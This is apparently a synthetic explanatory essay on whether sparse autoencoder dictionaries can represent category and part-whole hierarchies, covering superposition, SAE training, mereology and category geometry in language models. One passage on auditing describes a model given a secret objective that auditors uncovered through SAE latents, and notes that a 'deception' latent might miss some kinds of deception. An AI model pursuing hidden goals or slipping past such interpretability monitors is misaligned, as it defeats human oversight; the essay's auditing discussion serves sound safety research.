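# Can a flat list of features represent category and part-whole hierarchies inside a neural network?

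## Sparse feature dictionaries and what makes them flat

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of numbers in between. Interpretability research tries to explain those numbers in terms people can understand. One of its main tools is the sparse feature dictionary, a list of directions that an automatic procedure extracts from the network, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as dogs, French text or legal terms. The list can have millions of entries, but it cannot record hierarchical relations between concepts, such as that a dog is a mammal (an is-a relation) or that a wheel is part of a car (a part-of relation).

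### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer updates in turn. The vector's value at a given layer is called an activation. According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it encodes everything the model has computed about the token up to that layer. An activation has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

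The obvious approach is to ask what each number means, and it mostly fails. In a one-layer language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look at directions in the space of activations, where a direction can mix many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features, meaning properties of the input that the model itself represents, correspond to such directions, and that an activation is a weighted sum of them:

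$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Only this last step has to be linear. Recognizing a dog in a photograph can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The best-known evidence predates today's language models. In word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that such word quadruplets are typically far from parallelograms until one projects out distractors such as word length. The hypothesis is still unproven, and Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description.

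A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but more than two when each feature was rare.

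Superposition relies on few features being present at once, because overlapping directions interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector. An input with no features gives the same activation, so no method of reading it could tell the two inputs apart.

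*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis in its usual formal version, as three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly orthogonal, and only a few of them are in use on any input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a simple linear measurement has to recover each one.

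### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover those directions from a large set of activations. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning and dates from the 1990s. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the version that scales to language models. It is a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active entries out of many. Each entry is called a latent, to distinguish what the SAE learned from the model's own features, since any given latent may or may not match one.

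In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation $x$ passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder computes one number per latent, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent whose number stays above zero is active, or "fires". The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction, which is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

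$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of all the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active per input, but a count has no useful gradient, so they penalize the sum instead. A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so its loss doesn't need the penalty.

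Researchers also choose the width, the total number of latents. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Width is not an estimate of how many features a model has, since latents can overlap or never fire. Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were live.

In a worked example, a dictionary has three latents in a two-dimensional space. Their decoder directions are (1, 0) for "mammal", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "car". The encoder measures along the same directions, and all offsets are zero.

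| Input | Activation $x$ | "mammal" | "dog" | "car" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| a cat | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| a car | (−0.9, −1.2) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | (−0.9, −1.2) |

For the dog, the encoder computes 2, 1 and −2, and the ReLU sets the −2 to 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which is the dog's original vector. Two latents are active on the dog and one on each of the other two inputs, so the average L0 is 4/3. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ would keep only "mammal" on the dog and return (2, 0), the vector for a cat.

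The penalty also distorts feature activations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for the dog is 0.3, all from the penalty. If the encoder understated "mammal" as 1.95, the loss would drop to 0.2975, so training favors the slightly wrong value. A description can also be bad even when its reconstruction error is low. Adding the dog and car activations to represent a dog in a car gives (1.1, −0.2). Only "mammal" fires on it, at 1.1. The squared error is only 0.04, but the description includes neither the dog nor the car.

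### Labels and probes

The latents in that table already had names, but those in a trained dictionary don't. Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the inputs on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they share. When there are millions of latents, a language model does this instead. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, the model reads text that activates the latent, writes a description, and then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 for one latent, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11 for another.

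These labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every "stop" scored well. Such errors matter for studying hierarchy because they mistake a narrow category for a broad one. For example, a latent labeled "mammal" may fire only on pets.

Unlike a sparse dictionary, a linear probe starts with a concept that the researcher has chosen. To build a probe for mammals, the researcher gathers activations from inputs that do and do not mention mammals, labels them, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that separates the two groups. The weights form a direction, and the probe detects only that concept. Researchers often use probes to check dictionaries. If a probe detects mammals easily and no latent does, the dictionary has missed something.

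A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks. A failed linear probe, in turn, doesn't show that the information is absent. Suppose a model stores two rare features in a single number, as the first minus the second. A ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly because they seldom occur together, but the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation (the features add up to the activation) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover the features), and show that linear accessibility requires more neurons.

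### What "flat" means

Written out latent by latent, with $d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$, the decoder is a plain sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

A dictionary is flat when its latents' contributions add together and nothing records that one latent includes another or belongs to another. Shuffling the latents, while keeping each one's encoder weights with its decoder direction, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The order of the columns is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so a latent's position carries no information. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) calls it a basic limitation of sparse autoencoders that they neither use nor represent semantic relationships between the concepts they learn.

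Some newer SAEs order their latents from broad to fine, but this order alone does not make a hierarchy. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) observes that these designs still don't specify how individual features relate to each other. For example, the order can place "mammal" in a coarser group than "dog" without showing whether "dog" belongs under "mammal" or "vehicle".

The training objective also takes no account of how the input is arranged. An SAE for an image model processes each small patch of the image separately, and Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged. Moving a wheel from under a car to the sky can therefore affect the loss only through the context that the model has already encoded in each patch's activation.

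A flat dictionary can still contain both a "mammal" latent and a "dog" latent. The one in the table does, and its "mammal" latent is active on the dog, but that regularity comes from the inputs. If the same dictionary is given the activation (0, 1), "dog" fires alone and the reconstruction is perfect. The result represents a dog that is not a mammal, and nothing in the dictionary's weights prevents this or in its loss penalizes it.

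### Express, learn, read off

Can such a list represent a hierarchy, then? The word "represent" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether a flat dictionary can *express* the hierarchy. It can if some choice of latents gives each concept its own latent, active on the inputs that fall under the concept, while the sum of the latents' contributions still reconstructs the activations. The table shows that this is possible for a small is-a hierarchy, since the latents for "mammal" and "dog" are active on the right inputs and their contributions add up to the activations.

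Another question is whether training will learn that dictionary. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and contains no term for getting categories right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, but uselessly, by scattering latents densely through the space with no structure. Realistic dictionaries have milder faults. A general latent may split into several narrow ones, or stop firing on some of its special cases. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that replacing the SAE's quick encoder with a slower method that solves for the best sparse code on each input did not help, because the learned decoder directions were substantially wrong. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) likewise presents its negative result as a gap between what sparse coding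 can recover in principle and what trained SAEs find, and explicitly not as a proof of impossibility.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that training pushes a dictionary toward the real features. For example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This is efficient until they see a tree alone and have to call it a sidewalktree without the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are then more efficient. The researchers predict from a formal version of this argument that large enough SAEs, with suitable sparsity, recover broad and narrow features together. They tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and recovery at every level peaked at one of the two largest widths. This is the best current evidence that flat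 training can find both levels. It comes from two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, so it may not carry over to the inner layers of a chatbot. The argument also doesn't apply to features that always occur together in the training data, because nothing in the data can separate them.

Even with a perfect dictionary, someone still has to work out the hierarchy, because the dictionary doesn't record that latent 48,213 stands above latent 907. The angle between decoder directions is weak evidence. In the table, "mammal" and "dog" are at right angles, as two unrelated concepts might be, and Garg and colleagues prove that different features can have highly correlated directions and still be perfectly readable. Patterns of firing are more promising, since "mammal" should be active wherever "dog" is, but they depend on which inputs are collected and on latents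 firing reliably. The labels may also refer to the wrong level, as the "stop" example showed.

This matters for auditing a model, which means checking it for hidden or harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a secret objective, and a team of auditors quickly identified it by looking at which SAE latents fired when the model behaved worryingly. An auditor who relies on a "deception" latent needs it to fire on every kind of deception, including kinds for which the dictionary has a narrower latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that broad latents may fail to fire in such cases.

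## Is-a and part-of are different relations

We expect a "deception" latent to fire on every kind of deception because each kind has an is-a relation to deception. A part-of relation doesn't justify the same expectation, since a wheel is part of a car, but a wheel leaning against a garage wall gives us no reason to expect a "car" latent to fire. Anyone inferring a hierarchy from firing patterns therefore has to know which relation they are looking for.

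### Is-a: one category inside another

The is-a relation holds between two categories when everything in the narrower one, the child, is also in the broader one, the parent. "A dog is a mammal" then means

$$\forall x\;(\mathrm{dog}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{mammal}(x))$$

or in words, anything that is a dog is also a mammal. The relation is transitive: if dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, dogs are animals. It also supports inheritance, since whatever is true of every mammal is true of every dog. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, surveys computer systems that store knowledge as networks of concepts, and inheritance is a large part of their appeal. A fact needs recording only once, at the most general concept it applies to.

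Members of a category inherit facts that apply to each member, but not facts about the category as a whole. Every elephant inherits the property of having an age, but none inherits "the oldest elephant", which describes the whole class. Some systems allow exceptions by treating "elephants are grey" as a default, so an elephant can be pink, but the strict systems that Weida concentrates on do not.

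Researchers drew is-a links in such networks for years without agreeing on what the links meant. Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogued the common readings and suggested breaking the link into simpler components. In Weida's summary, four of the readings connect one category to another:

- The members of one category are a subset of the members of the other.
- A universal conditional holds, as in the formula above.
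- One category is "a kind of" the other, which is the same conditional restricted to kinds, so that arbitrary predicates don't count.
- One concept contains the other in its definition. To be a triangle is to be a polygon with three sides.

Weida considers the differences a matter of nuance. That seems right for dogs and mammals, but the differences matter for categories that only happen to be nested. If every dog in a collection of photographs is a pet, the dogs there are a subset of the pets, although a dog doesn't need an owner to be a dog. Firing patterns can show only that one category is a subset of another, and only for the inputs collected.

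Brachman's catalogue also covers membership, which links an individual to a category, as in "Clyde is an elephant". Membership does not chain the way is-a links between categories do. Clyde is an elephant and the elephant is a species, but Clyde is not a species. Ontogenesis (2010), a blog about building formal inventories of concepts, lists instance-of, member-of and part-of as relations that people easily confuse with is-a. Firing patterns don't distinguish instance-of from is-a, because a latent for one politician should nest within a latent for politicians in general, just as "dog" nests within "mammal".

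### Part-of: the axioms and the varieties

The formal study of parthood is called mereology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) starts from three axioms:

- Everything is part of itself.
- Any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing.
- No two things are part of each other.

A proper part is any part other than the thing itself. Most theories add the supplementation principle, which says that a thing with one proper part must have another part that does not overlap it. If the handle is a proper part of the mug, something must remain when the handle is removed. Philosophers have disputed all of these principles, sometimes with exotic cases such as a wall that shrinks, travels back in time and becomes one of its own bricks.

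These axioms don't distinguish part-of from is-a. Every category includes itself, inclusion is transitive, and two categories that include each other have the same members. Supplementation has a counterpart too, since if dogs are only some of the mammals, then some mammals are not dogs. So a tree of concepts recovered from a model could be a taxonomy or a parts list, and we can't tell which from its shape alone. The two relations differ in what a link implies about a particular object. A dog is a mammal and inherits what is true of mammals, whereas a wheel is not a car and does not inherit the car's seats or top speed.

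Part-of is also less uniform than is-a. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, 1987) sorts the ways English speakers use "part of" into six types, based on whether the part has a particular position that supports its function, whether it is the same kind of thing as the whole, and whether it can in principle be separated from the whole.

| Type | Example | Functional position? | Same kind as the whole? | Separable? |
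|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel, bicycle | no | no | no |
| Phase of an activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place in an area | Everglades, Florida | no | yes | no |

People can easily mistake members of a collection for members of a category. An oak belongs to the category of trees because it resembles other trees, but it belongs to a forest because it stands near other trees.

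The count of six part-whole relations is not definitive. When the same researchers asked people to sort examples, they found three major types (Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston, 1988, *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations*): ordinary parts (a cup and its handle), stuff (a cup and its china) and phases (growing up and adolescence). Some philosophers deny that the stuff a thing is made of, or a member of a group, counts as a part.

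### Why chains of parts break

A musician's hand is part of the musician, and the musician is part of the orchestra, but the hand is not part of the orchestra. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Part Whole Relations* discusses whether this case shows that part-of is not transitive or whether the example is flawed.

Winston and colleagues argue that the example fails because it uses "part of" in two senses. In their own version, Simpson's arm is part of Simpson and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department. The arm is a component of Simpson, while Simpson is a member of the department. The chain holds when "part of" keeps a single meaning. For example, the carburetor is part of the engine and the engine is part of the car, so the carburetor is part of the car.

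Mereologists usually reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that there is one broad relation of parthood and it is always transitive. Some narrower relations, such as being a *direct* part, are not. On this view the musician's hand is part of the orchestra, but not a direct part.

Winston and colleagues give a failed inference for each of the 15 ways to pair two of their part-of types. The evidence is mostly their own sense of which conclusions are wrong, and some of it is weak. For example, they say "This tree is part of Germany" doesn't follow from the tree being part of the Black Forest and the Black Forest being part of Germany, but I suspect few people would reject that conclusion. A safer conclusion is that mixing types makes a chain unreliable, which is still a practical difference from is-a. If A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, we can add the link from A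 to C without checking anything else. With part-of, we first need to know the type of each link.

### What each relation implies for firing

In an ideal dictionary, each latent fires exactly when its concept is present, so an is-a relation appears as a one-way implication between latents. The "mammal" latent fires whenever the "dog" latent does, but "dog" does not always fire when "mammal" does, because some mammals are cats. The usual measure of this implication is activation coverage, the share of inputs activating the child latent that also activate the supposed parent latent. For an ideal pair, coverage is 100%.

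Part-of leaves no fixed pattern. "Wheels are parts of cars" could mean that every wheel belongs to a car, which is false because bicycles have wheels too. It could mean that every car has wheels, which is normally true, but a photograph taken from above may not show them. An invented set of 1,000 photographs makes the contrast concrete:

| A and B | Photos with A | Photos with B | Photos with both | Share of A photos with B | Share of B photos with A |
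|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, mammal | 40 | 200 | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| wheel, car | 120 | 150 | 90 | 75% | 60% |
| leash, dog | 30 | 40 | 24 | 80% | 60% |
| beak, bird | 50 | 60 | 50 | 100% | 83% |

A test for implication correctly identifies a dog as a kind of mammal and does not classify a wheel as a kind of car. But it can't identify a wheel as part of a car either, because wheels co-occur with cars in much the same way as leashes do with dogs, and a leash is not part of a dog. The test would also wrongly classify a beak as a kind of bird, because beaks in these photographs appear only on birds.

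How badly the test fails depends on the kind of part. Winston and colleagues, following earlier linguists, distinguish parts that a whole normally has, such as the fingers of a hand, from optional ones, such as the refrigerator in a kitchen. Refrigerators can also be found outside kitchens, so coverage could be low in both directions. With collections, the implication can run from the whole to the part. Every photograph of a forest shows trees, so the test would classify a forest as a kind of tree. The test works better for portions, because a slice of pie is still pie and "pie" should fire on it.

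The unit of input also affects how much two latents overlap. Suppose an SAE reads images patch by patch, its "car" latent fires across the whole vehicle, and every wheel in the collection belongs to a car. Then "car" fires on every patch that shows a wheel, so "wheel" has perfect coverage by "car". But comparing the same latents across whole photographs of roofs and bonnets would show that cars often appear without visible wheels.

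Finding parts takes some evidence beyond co-occurrence. Zhang, Conia and Rago (2025), in *Meronymic Ontology Extraction via Large Language Models*, built parts lists for products from customer reviews. They used co-occurrence only to find candidate pairs, selecting sentences that mention exactly two aspects of a product, such as a watch and its strap. They then asked a language model whether the first was part of the second, the second part of the first, or neither. They also note that most work on extracting such structures from text has focused on is-a relations.

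Even for is-a, the 100% figure is a prediction about an ideal dictionary for a model that represents both concepts. A model may process "the dog barked" without representing "mammal", and then an inactive "mammal" latent is accurate.

### Some hard cases

A tennis racket is not a kind of tennis, and whether it is part of tennis is less clear. Serving is a phase of the game, whereas a racket is a piece of equipment, although Winston and colleagues do allow that a deck of cards is part of playing bridge. Firing patterns could easily mislead, because a latent labelled "tennis" may respond to tennis as a topic. Any text about a tennis racket is on that topic, so the "tennis" latent would fire whenever the "tennis racket" latent did. This nesting is real, but "mentions a tennis racket" and "is about tennis" are properties of texts.

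Paris is an instance of a city and a part of France, but not a kind of France. But "in Paris" implies "in France", so latents for the two locations should nest as those for a category and its parent would. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's success with places therefore doesn't show that a dictionary would recover the relation between wheels and cars. A place inside a region is also not always part of it. Winston and colleagues point out that West Berlin was not part of East Germany, even though East Germany surrounded it.

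A chapter is part of a book, but a "chapter" latent need not fire on a book that has no chapters. If the latents instead track where a passage comes from, every passage in a book's chapter is also in the book, so "chapter" firing again implies that "book" fires. Eggs and chickens often co-occur in recipes and on farms, but a laid egg is neither a kind of chicken nor part of one. The closest part-whole reading is that the egg is a phase of a chicken's life, but a photograph of an omelette gives no evidence of that relation.

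The two relations are even harder to tell apart for abstract concepts. Winston and colleagues observe that frying can be seen as a part of cooking or a type of it, and honesty as a part or a type of virtue. Many of the concepts an auditor cares about are ambiguous in the same way. Flattery, for example, might be a kind of manipulation or one step in a longer manipulation. If it is a kind, a "manipulation" latent must fire whenever a "flattery" latent does, but this isn't required if it is a step.

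### Where the relations meet

Parts can still help to sort things into kinds. An oriole is a kind of bird, has wings and is brightly coloured, which Winston and colleagues use to show that is-a, part-of and attribution answer different questions about the same animal. When people list the properties of an object, they mix parts with other attributes. The mixture is reasonable, because any part yields an attribute of the whole:

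$$\mathrm{has\text{-}wing}(x) \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists y\,(\mathrm{wing}(y) \wedge \mathrm{part}(y, x))$$

A wing is part of a bird, not a kind of bird. But birds have wings, so "has wings" can stand above "bird" in an is-a hierarchy, and the ordinary implication test applies to it, with rare exceptions such as injured birds. Such attributes also pass down the hierarchy: if mammals have hearts, dogs have hearts. The part-of relation still holds when we move up from "bird" to "creature". Because wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, wings are parts of creatures, but it doesn't follow that wings are creatures or that all creatures have wings.

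Attributes like these seldom produce a single tree. Bats have wings and are mammals, so "bat" belongs under both "mammal" and "winged animal", and neither category includes the other. A concept lattice, which is a taxonomy computed from a table of objects and attributes, allows a category to have several parents.

All of this depends on distinguishing parts from attributes, which are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade their extracted relations using criteria that accepted a "logical part, property, or characteristic" of the parent. That may do little harm in a parts list for a watch, but in a feature dictionary, a latent for wings and a latent for having wings should behave differently. A chicken wing on a plate should activate only "wing", while a sparrow seen with its wings hidden should activate only "has wings". Yet both latents could fire most strongly on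 birds in flight, and someone naming them from their top examples would probably call both "wings".

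## How category hierarchies appear in model representations

A dictionary can recover "a dog is a mammal" from a model's activations only if those activations encode the relation in some way. A precise theory describes this encoding, but researchers seriously disagree about how much of the predicted structure would appear in any set of vectors. Most of the evidence comes from the final layer of language models, which determines the next token.

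### A vector for each category

At the final layer, the model has turned the text so far into one vector, $\ell$. It also has a fixed vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The dot product $\ell \cdot g(y)$ is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. If we add a vector $v$ to $\ell$, the log-odds between two tokens change by

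$$v \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from this fact in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They treat a category as a set of tokens. The set for "animal" contains "dog", "owl", "trout" and so on, and a subcategory's set lies inside its parent's. A direction represents "animal" if adding it to $\ell$ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it must not change the odds of mammal words relative to bird words, or it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

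The geometry follows in four steps:

1. Adding the animal direction leaves the odds of "dog" against "owl" unchanged, so both words have the same dot product with it. The same holds for any two animal words and for any two non-animal words. A suitable choice of origin makes the non-animal value zero.
2. The shared value for animal words gives the direction a natural length, which turns it into a vector, $\ell_{\text{animal}}$.
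3. The difference $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents the contrast between mammals and other animals.
4. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ must not affect that contrast, so the two vectors are at right angles:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

A child's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus an orthogonal refinement. Further down the tree, each refinement is also orthogonal to the one before it.

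Step 4 depends on how we measure angles. If we stretch the token vectors along one direction and shrink the context vectors along it to match, every probability stays the same but the angles change, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine which angles are right. Park and colleagues use whitening, which centres the token vectors and rescales them to vary equally in all directions. Without the rescaling, the orthogonality disappears in their tests.

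Sibling categories should form a simplex, the general term for shapes like triangles and tetrahedra. If the vectors for mammals, birds and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammals against birds. If the model can set the three probabilities freely, the vectors must therefore form a triangle. Similarly, four siblings must form a tetrahedron.

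A vocabulary of four words is enough to check the arithmetic:

| Word | Vector | Category it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0, 0, 0) | mammal |
| owl | (0, 3, 0, 0) | bird |
| trout | (0, 0, 3, 0) | fish |
| oak | (0, 0, 0, 3) | plant |

Each narrow category has one word here, so its vector is that word's vector. The vector for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 0). Its dot product is 3 with each animal word and 0 with "oak". Adding it to the context therefore multiplies the odds of "dog" against "oak" by $e^3$, or about 20, but does not change the odds of "dog" against "owl". The refinement from "animal" to "mammal" is (3, 0, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 1, 0) = (2, −1, −1, 0), whose dot product with "animal" is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The vectors for the three narrow animal categories are the corners of a triangle with the "animal" vector at its centre.

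### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by meaning, with broader categories above narrower ones. Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from it, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and tested it on the remaining 30%. Members of the category should score 1 on this test and other words 0. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. The words in a category therefore share a direction that also applies to members not used to estimate it.

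The researchers also tested whether shifting a parent's contrast affects its children's contrasts. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual word pairs did shift, in both directions. This test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the change in log-odds is just the dot product given above, whatever the context. It measures the same angles again, and here the researchers estimated the vectors from all the words.

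Finally, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The values were close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, and results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

### How much would arbitrary vectors show?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these patterns arise almost automatically. Rerunning the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced similar right angles and simplices. Random, untrained token vectors also produced them.

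The four-word example shows why, because its arithmetic never used the fact that dogs, owls and trout are animals. If we group "dog", "owl" and "oak" as "blegs" instead, the vector for "bleg" is (1, 1, 0, 1) and all the right angles remain. The word vectors in the example are orthogonal to one another, and whitening can always make them so when a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so the orthogonality can only be approximate. But random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with cosines that typically differ from 0 by about 0.02.

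The objection is decisive against the evidence from simplices. Three points in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always form a triangle, so we learn very little from finding one.

In a reply, Park accepted that the first version of the experiments lacked baselines and described several that the second version added. One baseline for the right-angle test replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category, which moves the cosine between the parent vector $p$ and the child-minus-parent vector $c - p$ far from 0. This shift is expected from geometry alone. If $p$ and $c$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.71, because subtracting $p$ leaves a vector that points partly away from it. The control shows that some pairs of vectors fail the test, but it doesn't show that meaning matters.

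A second baseline shuffles the token vectors but keeps the category memberships, so a "child" might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its "parent" the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angle remains, so nesting alone is enough to produce the headline result. Park and colleagues explain that if a parent's vector is the mean of many random vectors and the child's is the mean of some of them, the difference between the two means is orthogonal to the parent's vector.

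In the most informative control, the researchers broke the nesting by drawing 70% of the words separately for each category, so that a child's sample included words missing from its parent's. The shuffled vectors then had cosines of around −0.2, while those of the real vectors stayed near 0. Some property of the real vectors therefore preserves the right angle, presumably that words in a natural category are similar enough for any large sample to give much the same vector.

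I think similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy, because nesting doesn't produce it. In Gemma, "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, as do other neighbours in WordNet. After shuffling, siblings are nearly orthogonal. In the four-word example, they are exactly orthogonal because opposing refinements cancel the animal component that the siblings share.

The critics' other example was emotions. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, objected that joy and sadness looked orthogonal when they should be opposites. Park replied that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. They were therefore neither orthogonal nor opposite, which is roughly what one might expect for two emotion categories.

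Baselines also have to be specific to the model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) measured dozens of open models and found that token embeddings in some remain nearly orthogonal, as they are at random initialisation, while those in others are not. Right angles can also arise for reasons that don't involve hierarchy. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derived near-orthogonality for *unrelated* concepts from a simplified model of training, though they warn that its conditions can fail in practice.

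### An explanation from word counts

There are two proposed explanations for the hierarchy in Gemma's vectors, if it is real. Park and colleagues derive it from how category vectors ought to behave. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a very similar structure from how often words appear near each other.

They counted word pairs within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. For words $i$ and $j$, they compared the observed frequency of the pair, $P_{ij}$, with the frequency expected by chance, $P_i P_j$:

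$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

$M$ is 0 for a pair of words that occurs together as often as chance predicts, 2/3 for a pair that does so twice as often, and never more than 2. Removing words with ambiguous meanings left 11,735, each matched to one WordNet category. On average, $M$ fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between two words in the hierarchy. The fitted curve in the main example is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, which gives 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three.

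These counts determine the vectors in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The dot product of two word2vec vectors approximates the corresponding entry of $M$, so Nava and Wyart could work out the principal components, the main directions along which the vectors vary. They proved that, in a balanced tree where $M$ is positive and falls with distance, the largest component has the same sign for every word. Other components separate branches, and those separating broad branches are at least as large as those separating narrow ones.

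For a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the fitted curve gives these sizes (eigenvalues):

| Component | Size |
|---|---|
| shared by all seven words | 3.47 |
| plants against animals | 2.71 |
| flowers against trees | 1.80 |
| birds against fish | 1.80 |

The plant–animal component is larger because it pools six words, while the bird–fish component has only two.

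To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 balanced 15-word trees from WordNet for each starting word. They compared the predicted leading components with those of word2vec vectors and of Gemma-2B's unembeddings. Both matched the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The match in Gemma is more surprising because the theory doesn't model how a transformer trains.

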